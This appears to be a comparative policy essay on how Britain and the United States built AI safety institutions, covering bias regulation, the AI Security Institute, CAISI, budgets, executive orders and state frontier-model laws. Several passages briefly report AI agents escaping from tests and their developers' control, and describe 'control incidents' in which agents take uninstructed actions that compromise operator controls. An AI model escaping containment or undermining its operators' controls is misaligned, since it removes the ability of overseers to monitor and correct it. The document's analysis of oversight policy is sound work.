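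The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had much more power and could fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. In 2020 it published guidance on AI and on how organisations should explain automated decisions. It later audited suppliers of AI recruitment software and made almost 300 recommendations. Some of the tools let employers filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's sex and ethnicity from their names.

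The office also came close to regulating a frontier model. In October 2023 it threatened enforcement against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, over a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. The office was investigating whether Snap had properly assessed the privacy risks to its users, many of them children. Snap produced a fuller assessment, and the office closed the case in May 2024. The office was enforcing data protection law against the company that used OpenAI's model, so it was irrelevant to the case whether the model could help someone attack a computer network.

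Parliament had encouraged this approach. Ritchie and colleagues found that regulatory discussion centred on bias and discrimination even as concern about catastrophic risk grew in Britain. In 2016 a Commons committee worried about biased systems but wanted more study before any regulation, and in 2018 a Lords committee found existing rules sufficient. Brexit then gave ministers an economic reason for restraint. They could now write different rules from the EU's, and from 2021 they promoted a "pro-innovation" regime as a benefit of leaving.

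The White Paper of March 2023 made this national policy for AI. Ministers gave existing regulators five principles to apply in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge decisions. They proposed no new law and kept the previous year's rule that Britain should regulate the use of AI, not the technology. They saw that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products like ChatGPT, might not fit this approach, but they thought it "premature to take specific regulatory action" and feared stifling innovation.

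Under this system, the medicines regulator was responsible for a frontier model built into a diagnostic device. If a company used the same model to rank job applicants, the data protection and equality regulators could intervene. But no British regulator was responsible for the model while its developer was still testing it in California, before anyone had put it to use. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, called the plan "toothless exhortation".

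### From adoption to safety in seven months

In April 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, intended to give Britain its own AI capabilities and encourage businesses and public services to adopt the technology. According to Ritchie and colleagues, its operating model came from Britain's Covid-19 vaccine taskforce, which had brought in outside experts and bought vaccines unusually fast.

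The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak in May and discussed existential risk. They argued that Britain could lead an international summit on the subject. In June he announced the summit and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of the taskforce. Hogarth had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so he could get decisions without seeking approval at each level of a department.

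Hogarth later wrote that when he arrived, the department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher. He recruited others from universities and AI companies, and brought in specialist organisations, including the evaluation group now called METR. Ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce. Shortly before the November summit, Sunak said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but that Britain would not "rush to regulate". He then turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with a mandate to make rapid advances in AI less of a surprise to Britain and humanity.

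In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, the government had converted a body for promoting AI into one for testing its dangers. The conversion was easy because the taskforce was only a few months old, as Pierson's urn model would predict. It had no statute to amend, few staff and no established group of beneficiaries to object.

The new institute drew little on the bodies that had worked on bias. It recruited its specialists from laboratories and universities, and its tests had little in common with a bias review or a data protection audit. In September 2023, while the taskforce was recruiting, the government closed the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The following February it renamed the centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and kept it inside the technology department. The Information Commissioner's Office continued to regulate data protection with its existing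 powers, so the overall change was layering, with a new body added alongside the old ones.

This counts against the head-start view, since there is little sign that early staff helped build the new capacity. The hindrance view fits somewhat better, because Britain hired plenty of specialists but they worked apart from the regulators who could act on their findings.

### The institute drops bias

At its launch, the institute was meant to study everything from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2024, SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reported that a House of Lords committee had found government policy had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to opportunities, near-term security and societal risks. It also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence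 over the people who write its rules.

A year later ministers narrowed the focus further. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. On the same day the government announced a partnership on using AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute tests.

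Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and society, objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work. He feared that a range of harms would go unaddressed, including some that the government had earlier promised to tackle through the institute. Kyle had said in his announcement that the institute's work would not change and that the new focus was a logical next step. Both could be partly right. The institute's technical teams had worked mainly on severe risks from the start, so the announcement changed its public remit more than its daily work. But people worried about bias could no longer cite that remit when asking the institute to do more.

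Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have wanted to match the language of the new Trump administration, some of whose supporters saw "AI safety" as a left-wing cause. If so, the institute lost the last formal trace of the first framing for diplomatic reasons.

Dropping bias there would have mattered less if other regulators had dealt with it well. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026) described the law on such harms as "patchy and confused". Many regulators handle some part of the problem, but no single body coordinates them. The committee's examples included software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for discipline without reasonable cause.

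The committee also complained that large developers can pass legal liability to the businesses that use their systems, even when those businesses cannot spot or prevent the harm. It wanted the law to apply to the developers themselves. Members reached this view by studying discrimination and privacy, which suggests that regulating only the uses of AI has also served the early agenda badly.

### A laboratory that has to ask

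The institute's strength is its technical staff, which Narayan (2026) put at over a hundred in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as minister for AI. The EU's AI safety unit had about 40 people in total at around the same time. The institute had tested more than 30 models by December 2025, and its budget for the 2025–26 financial year was roughly £66 million.

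The institute's current budget is harder to establish. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced another £500 million in the autumn Budget, but that sum has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the institute.

Every test of an unreleased model depends on the developer's consent. Companies have reasons to give it, since the institute may find flaws that their own staff missed, and a good relationship with a government is useful. But in 2024, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*, a Commons committee found that the institute had not been able to access some developers' models before release, although such testing was meant to be central to its work. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused, which was about all a government could do without a law.

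In 2026 American officials also interfered with the institute's access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, then reversed the decision. The Telegraph published its story on 11 October, and the next day British ministers announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with the developers and the American government.

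A British law might not have prevented this. If the US government had insisted, an American company would have had to choose which government to obey, and it might have kept the model out of Britain altogether. But a law would at least have legally required the company to cooperate, which no British rule did at the time.

A voluntary system also relies heavily on personal relationships, and the people involved sometimes go to work for AI companies. Matt Clifford, who had helped prepare the 2023 summit and had advised the prime minister on AI, took a global lobbying role with Anthropic in 2026 while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funder. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter to Narayan, the MP Chi Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. She also asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after several OpenAI agents had escaped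 from a test that July.

### October's answer came from cyber security law

On 12 October 2026 the government set out its response in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Officials would consider how organisations could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps defend the country's computer networks, would work out how to respond when an AI agent caused an incident. The government would also extend two pilots in which frontier models had helped find and fix over a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems, and it promised to support ways of verifying developers' claims.

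The main legal measure was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extend them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Operators would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers said they would explore strengthening the bill and the wider regime to deal with AI systems that evade human oversight.

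Stix and Maas predicted that governments would use existing regulations as second-best tools for new AI problems, and British ministers were doing so here. But the tool came from cyber security, and the earlier work on bias contributed nothing to it. It also only partly fits the problem. A hospital that reports an attack within a day helps officials contain the damage, but the developer of the model behind the attack may have known for weeks that the model could do such things, and it doesn't have to tell anyone unless ministers add a duty on developers.

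Ministers had found it easier to legislate on particular uses of AI. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI Safety* describes new powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to make AI safety regulations, particularly on illegal AI-generated content. Ministers had not used these powers by mid-October. In his speech, Narayan said he was proud to have banned the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and to have announced a social media ban for children under 16.

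Narayan also recalled the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little because nobody could enforce them, so the government appointed four inspectors. He concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as laws. Britain had the opposite problem with frontier AI in 2026, because it had the experts but lacked the law.

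The day after the speech, officials gave evidence to the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said the officials had admitted that the government still had not decided how or when to act. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, likewise described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

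### Ten gaps

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the first report from its new AI inquiry. The MPs called the institute's work invaluable and identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Labour members held seven of the eleven seats, so the criticism came largely from the government's own side. The table matches each gap to the component of capacity it mainly affects.

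| Gap | Component of capacity |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Legal power |
| No statutory power to get access to models | Legal power and information |
| No independent verification of companies' safety claims | Information |
| Too little control over training, containment and internal use before release | Legal power |
| No requirement for evidence of safety before release | Information |
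| No mandatory incident reporting | Information |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Legal power |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Legal power |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Legal power |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Information |

None of the ten is a shortage of technical skill. The MPs did warn that the government must keep and refresh its expertise, but they treated the institute as a strength to protect. In 2022, the Alan Turing Institute had reported that ordinary regulators lacked AI expertise. Within about three years, a new body had supplied that expertise, but the legal position had hardly changed.

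The decision to regulate only uses leaves several gaps. A law about uses does not cover a model that escapes during training, because nobody is using it yet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download and run. It cannot take them back, so a regulator who waits to see how people use the model has missed the best chance to act.

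The committee thought no single measure would be enough. Its recommendations included targeted legislation, a duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The MPs also wanted a digital rights framework with remedies for people harmed by AI, which would put the early concerns about bias and privacy in the same programme as catastrophic risk. Such a package might attract both civil rights groups and people worried about frontier models, much as Stix and Maas hoped.

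### The letter to the prime minister

Eleven days later the institute's directors wrote to Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister earlier in 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), they warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be accelerating development. Burnham read two passages aloud to senior MPs on 30 November, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes the transcript. The directors believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

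The letter is good evidence that, three years after Hogarth's appointment, specialists still had the capacity to put an alarming technical judgement in front of a prime minister within a day. Burnham had them publish it. The institute had by then worked under three prime ministers from two parties, and Burnham, a Labour politician, credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding it. The letter is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because the warning suited Burnham's plans. Britain was about to take over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, and he had already promised to put AI at the top of its agenda.

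Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement. Humans should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and the technology should serve the public good. He would also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. At home, the government's statement only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluation. Two of his principles closely match gaps that MPs wanted Parliament to close by law.

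### Why ministers have not legislated

In a BBC interview on 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for mandatory testing of frontier AI models. He said American and Chinese companies develop most of these models and Britain might lose access to them if it legislated, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Constantin reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) that the interview followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

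Reynolds's argument was about bargaining power. He did not say that the risks lie in how people use AI or that existing regulators can cope, arguments that ministers had dropped well before. In February 2024 Sunak's government accepted that every country would eventually want binding rules on the development of the most capable systems. Labour then promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto and again in the King's Speech, which set out its legislative plans. If the old framing had still been the main obstacle, neither party should have been willing to say this.

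Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Labour held back from legislating partly because it feared losing overseas investment, especially from the United States. Donald Trump's election in November 2024 made it even riskier for Britain to regulate American companies. Ministers also badly wanted AI to raise growth and improve public services, because they had promised not to raise taxes on working people and had left themselves little room to borrow. These economic and diplomatic reasons explain the delay since 2024 better than the first framing does.

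Their fear of losing access is reasonable, up to a point. In 2024 both Apple and Meta held back AI features in the EU and blamed its competition or data protection rules, and Britain is a much smaller market. But Ritchie and colleagues say the danger is greatest when a country demands something that companies do not already do elsewhere. A British duty to report serious incidents, modelled on the EU's or California's, would add little to what the same companies must already report to other governments. Compulsory testing by a British body before every release would be a bigger demand. Reynolds's argument is therefore strong against only some of the committee's proposals.

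The MPs also dispute the economics. They cite OECD estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, and argue that people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. In their view, ministers are risking the growth they hope to protect. That is plausible, though a prediction about public trust is much harder to test than a company's threat to withhold a product.

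The early policy is more plausibly to blame for Britain's position in 2023 and 2024. Ministers had chosen guidance over legislation, so when ChatGPT alarmed governments, Britain had no bill to add a chapter on frontier models to. The EU settled its rules in December 2023. Labour took office the following July, having promised legislation but with no bill before Parliament, and had about four months before the American election. Even a determined government would have struggled to consult on a law and pass it in that time.

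Yet ministers left AI to existing regulators partly to attract investment after Brexit, so a wish for economic growth helps explain both the 2023 White Paper and the 2026 refusal. This makes the UK a doubtful case of path dependence under Mahoney's strict test, which requires that earlier conditions not explain the first step.

The focus on bias does not explain why Britain lacks statutory powers either. The EU also began with discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, and it can now fine a frontier developer. The EU chose to address those harms through a binding law, while Britain chose principles and guidance. The EU's larger market made a binding law safer to attempt, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of that choice from the effect of market size.

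## The United States: does a civil-rights framing make later institutions fragile?

The American and British governments announced AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023, and neither institute had legal powers. Britain's has since worked under three prime ministers. The American one has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026 alone, and that June officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models.

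One explanation is that the civil-rights framing made AI safety a partisan issue. President Biden's officials treated AI harm largely as a matter of civil rights, and in 2023 they added catastrophic risk to the same agenda. On this account, Republicans then came to see AI safety as part of a left-wing programme and cut it back when they took office. This political reaction would have done the damage even if the first framing left the government's laws and staff able to handle catastrophic risk.

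### Old statutes, new software

Federal agencies began by applying laws that were decades old. The EEOC, the employment discrimination agency, started an initiative on AI in October 2021. In May 2022 it warned employers about software that screens out disabled applicants, for instance by rejecting anyone whose disability had caused a gap in employment. In May 2023 it explained how to apply an older rule of thumb to algorithms. Under that rule, a selection rate for one group that is less than four-fifths of another group's suggests a problem. In the EEOC's example, a scoring tool passes 48 of 80 white applicants (60%) and 12 of 40 Black applicants (30%), a ratio of 50%. The employer could be liable even if another company had designed the tool.

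The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most industries. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained face recognition on its customers' pictures, and made the company delete the resulting models. In July 2023 the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI, including some on how it assessed risks before releasing a model. The investigation covered privacy and false statements about people, not catastrophic risk. But an early agency had used a general power on a frontier developer within eight months of ChatGPT's release, as the head-start view would predict.

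In October 2022 the White House science office brought many of these concerns together in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles were safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. The Blueprint was not binding, but its first principle called for testing before deployment. Even the main civil-rights text therefore contained an idea officials could later apply to frontier models.

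### NIST's separate tradition

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, has no role in enforcing civil rights. In 2019 it tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers and found that many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. This research on bias also gave NIST practice in testing other organisations' AI and publishing the results.

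Congress told NIST to write guidance on AI risk in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, a law mainly about research and American leadership. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In workshop slides, NIST (2026) describes the framework as a way to manage risks to "individuals, organizations, and society", which is broad enough to cover both hiring tools and pathogens. The framework includes fairness, safety and security among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. In it, NIST also advises organisations to stop developing or deploying a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage those risks. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI that covered both harmful bias and help with chemical and biological weapons.

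The United States had two early approaches to AI harm, civil-rights enforcement and technical measurement. The Biden administration put its new safety institute, a body for testing frontier models, inside NIST. The institute grew out of the measurement tradition and drew little from the agencies that enforced civil rights.

### One order for two agendas

The two approaches came together in Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about the training, how they protected the model from theft, and their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Other sections required agencies to tackle algorithmic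 discrimination in hiring, housing, public benefits and criminal justice.

A combined order could attract people with different worries, as Stix and Maas had hoped, but it also gave opponents two reasons to attack it. The Republican platform of July 2024 used both, promising to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

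Officials had already carried out much of the order, so revoking it did not undo everything.

| Part of the 2023 order | What happened after January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Reports on very large training runs | The duty ended. The Commerce Department had proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Trump ordered a revision in May 2025 |
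| Safety institute at NIST | The administration kept it and renamed it |
| Agencies' own use of AI | New White House guidance in April 2025 kept testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses, with much less about equity |
| Guidance on algorithmic discrimination | The EEOC took its AI guidance offline, and Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority |

The civil-rights agenda lost its guidance and much of its enforcement, and the catastrophic-risk agenda lost the government's only general power to make frontier developers report on training and tests. But discrimination law stayed in place, and private plaintiffs could still sue under it. In May 2025 a federal judge let a lawsuit over alleged age bias in Workday's hiring software go forward on behalf of many applicants. No comparable federal law let anyone sue a developer for failing to report a dangerous test result.

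### One body, three names

The AI Safety Institute worked on severe risks from the start. In September 2024 the software trade association SIIA wrote to Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, in response to its draft guidance on misuse of "dual-use foundation models", general-purpose models that could also help someone do serious harm (*Request for Comment on NIST 800-1*, 2024). By then OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to models before release, and that autumn it tested models jointly with Britain.

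In March 2025, after Trump returned to office, NIST revised its agreement with outside scientists working with the institute. The new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing ideological bias. Whoever edited it apparently saw the three phrases as parts of one programme. The revision is some of the most direct evidence that the association with equity hurt the safety work.

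In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. But the centre kept testing models for dangerous abilities and security flaws. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in security and performance, and that their censorship might also pose risks.

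In autumn 2026 the body became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name does not imply a special interest in superhuman systems. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It is also supposed to help American technology dominate international standards and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation. Those last two duties may make it awkward for the centre to publish an alarming result about an American model.

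That short list of risks omits loss of control, but the centre has worked on it. In October 2026, after several agents had escaped from tests, it published voluntary advice with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. The ten practices include securing the monitoring system, keeping evidence, checking containment before restarting an agent and notifying the government. Each stage is tied to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework. As in Britain, the older work that officials reused for frontier AI came from computer security.

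### What $10 million pays for

The centre's basic funding barely changed after Biden left office, though a hostile administration might have been expected to cut it first. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, it was $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years. Congress had also given the institute little money under Biden.

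Published figures differ because they measure different things. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The $55 million figure comes from Congress's instructions for 2026, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, and covers AI work across all of NIST, with up to $10 million for the centre. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimated about $15 million because it included half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. By that estimate, the British institute has almost six times as much money as the centre. It also has more than three times the staff.

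In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million for the next fiscal year. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) describes the request, which would also fund 34 new staff for NIST's AI work. NIST as a whole would lose 54% of its funding, although about two-thirds of the cut comes from ending one-off projects that Congress had added. Of the new money for the centre, $5 million was for research and for publishing evaluations of frontier models, but in June officials told the centre to stop publishing these evaluations.

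Even $27 million might be far too little. IFP, a think tank that favours faster technological progress, estimated the centre would need at least $84 million a year for the AI readiness tasks in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress the centre could use more resources. People with the right skills can earn far more in industry, and he wanted to bring them into government for limited tours of duty.

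### Two directors and a gap in the reports

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head. In a letter to the Commerce Department, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) asked about reports that the White House had forced out Fall too. In early November the centre still had no permanent director.

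The order to stop publishing came in June. Gizmodo, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, described it as a pause in public reports on model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order. The Associated Press overstated the pause in November when it reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 17 July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of another Chinese model, appeared the same month. A report on Z.ai's next model came later, followed by the October advice on incidents. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on how to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities.

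NIST's list of the centre's publications includes joint testing with Britain, under Biden, of a model before its release. Since the centre was renamed in 2025, the named models it has publicly evaluated all appear to be Chinese. The June order may therefore have removed less from public view than the headlines suggested, but it made outsiders less likely to learn what the centre found in models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

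The centre may also have stopped publishing some findings on Chinese models. Trump's Action Plan had called for research on whether these models repeated Communist Party talking points, even though his administration was hostile to other work on bias. Khanna cited reporting that the centre's latest evaluations left this subject out.

Republicans also complained about secrecy. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) contains the senator's 30 June request to the White House. Budd praised the centre's experts and argued that open findings helped American companies and researchers. He wanted the centre to work with the intelligence agencies and still publish what it could.

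The Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, also reported that officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions. Critics feared that political staff might soften findings to please the industry. Supporters thought being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and perhaps money, as Ian Hogarth's direct line to Rishi Sunak had done for the British taskforce. But Hogarth had the prime minister's backing for an ambitious project, and the American centre had no permanent head to defend its staff.

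### Decisions move to the security agencies

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a new system for frontier models and gave the centre only a minor role in it. The order directed the treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers are then asked, but not required, to make a covered model available to the government for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

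*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch mistakes. The federation suggests that independent research centres with security clearances check the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Five Democratic senators raised similar concerns in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), questioning both the standards and the government's unpredictable treatment of new models.

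That treatment had included the use of legal power. In summer 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before the model went offline, but Transformer found that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome. Senior officials, presidential advisers and business leaders competed to shape the decision, and the treasury secretary and White House chief of staff later pressed the department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

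American officials could block a frontier model without a new AI law because export controls already existed. This complicates any comparison with Britain, whose institute has stronger links across government but no comparable power behind it. But the American officials had no public standard for when to block a model, and their best-known testers were not central to the decision. In documents on their new models, the companies credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. This is weak evidence about the centre's skill, because some American findings may have stayed classified or private. The centre's staff included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI.

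After reports that AI systems had escaped their developers' control, Trump turned to the companies again. On 29 September they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments he called "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

In early October Trump also announced the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the issue had gained a new venue. The first national body for AI, created in 2018, was a national security commission, so the new force was in some ways a return to an older American framing.

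### Putting the centre into law

A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre or leave it without work. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June with members of both parties, would amend the same 2020 law under which NIST wrote its risk framework. That early law did give Congress something to build on, though it dealt with research and competition. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

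On 25 June the House science committee unanimously approved the bill, which would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called that amount insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew his amendment because he could not yet tell how much the centre needed. Transformer gives another reason for the lower figure, a House rule that capped the amount the bill could authorise at $20 million. The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

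The committee's vote suggests that safety testing had not become a purely partisan cause. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger amount. But the bill offers only modest protection. It would let the centre continue roughly its current work with more stability, and it calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and gain more authority. Developers and officials deciding on export controls would not have to follow the centre's advice.

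In July 2024 a Senate committee had already approved a bipartisan bill to authorise the original institute, but the full Senate never voted on it. This is the kind of near miss Capoccia recommends studying, because it left the institute dependent on the executive branch when the presidency changed hands.

### Three states, three kinds of law

States had more room to legislate because Congress did so little. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) counted 31 states that had set up committees to study AI and analysed the 18 reports those committees had published. The reports gave more weight to benefits than to risks, and their discussions of risk were mostly brief and vague. So state politicians were not simply following a civil-rights agenda, although some of the best-known laws reflected one.

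Colorado passed the broadest of these in May 2024. The law required developers and users of AI in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Businesses objected to the cost, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill while asking legislators to improve it. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies on notice, explanations and a chance for human review. It is due to apply from January 2027.

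In September 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of frontier models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. A year later he signed the less strict Senate Bill 53, which relies mainly on transparency and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act also began as a stricter bill. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on changes that removed the ban and brought it closer to California's law.

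| | Colorado's 2024 law | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | Discrimination in important decisions | Catastrophic risk from frontier models | Catastrophic risk from frontier models |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting | 90 days after finding discrimination | 15 days for a critical safety incident, 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours for a safety incident |
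| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Position in December 2026 | Replaced before it took effect | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

California's legislators gave the state's emergency office a role in Senate Bill 53 and passed over two obvious alternatives: the privacy agency, which was writing rules on automated decisions, and the civil rights regulator, whose new rules on hiring software took effect in October 2025. New York's legislators chose a department that supervises banks and insurers and already requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Both legislatures bypassed the early specialists in AI harm, and they seem to have placed more value on experience with emergencies or large companies.

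But Colorado's 2024 law, which was mainly about discrimination, also bypassed the state's civil-rights agency and gave only the attorney general the power to enforce it. Legislators may have preferred an official who can take companies to court. The choice of office is therefore poor evidence that privacy and civil-rights bodies had proved unsuitable for catastrophic risk.

The two agendas coexist more easily in state law than they did in Biden's order. California kept its rules on automated decisions and added a separate statute on frontier models, a clear case of layering. New York State also added a frontier-model statute, after New York City had required bias audits for hiring tools. Both are Democratic states with experience of regulating technology, and many of the leading developers are based in California, so politics and location could explain the frontier laws just as well as early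 framing does.

Federal lawmakers have tried to override such laws. The Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a tax and spending bill in July 2025, and MeriTalk reported that negotiators later left a similar proposal out of the annual defence bill. In June 2026 Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a broader draft that would override many state laws for three years, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). In exchange, large frontier developers would have to publish risk reports and hire auditors licensed by the federal centre, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Most Democrats thought the override too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in that Congress.

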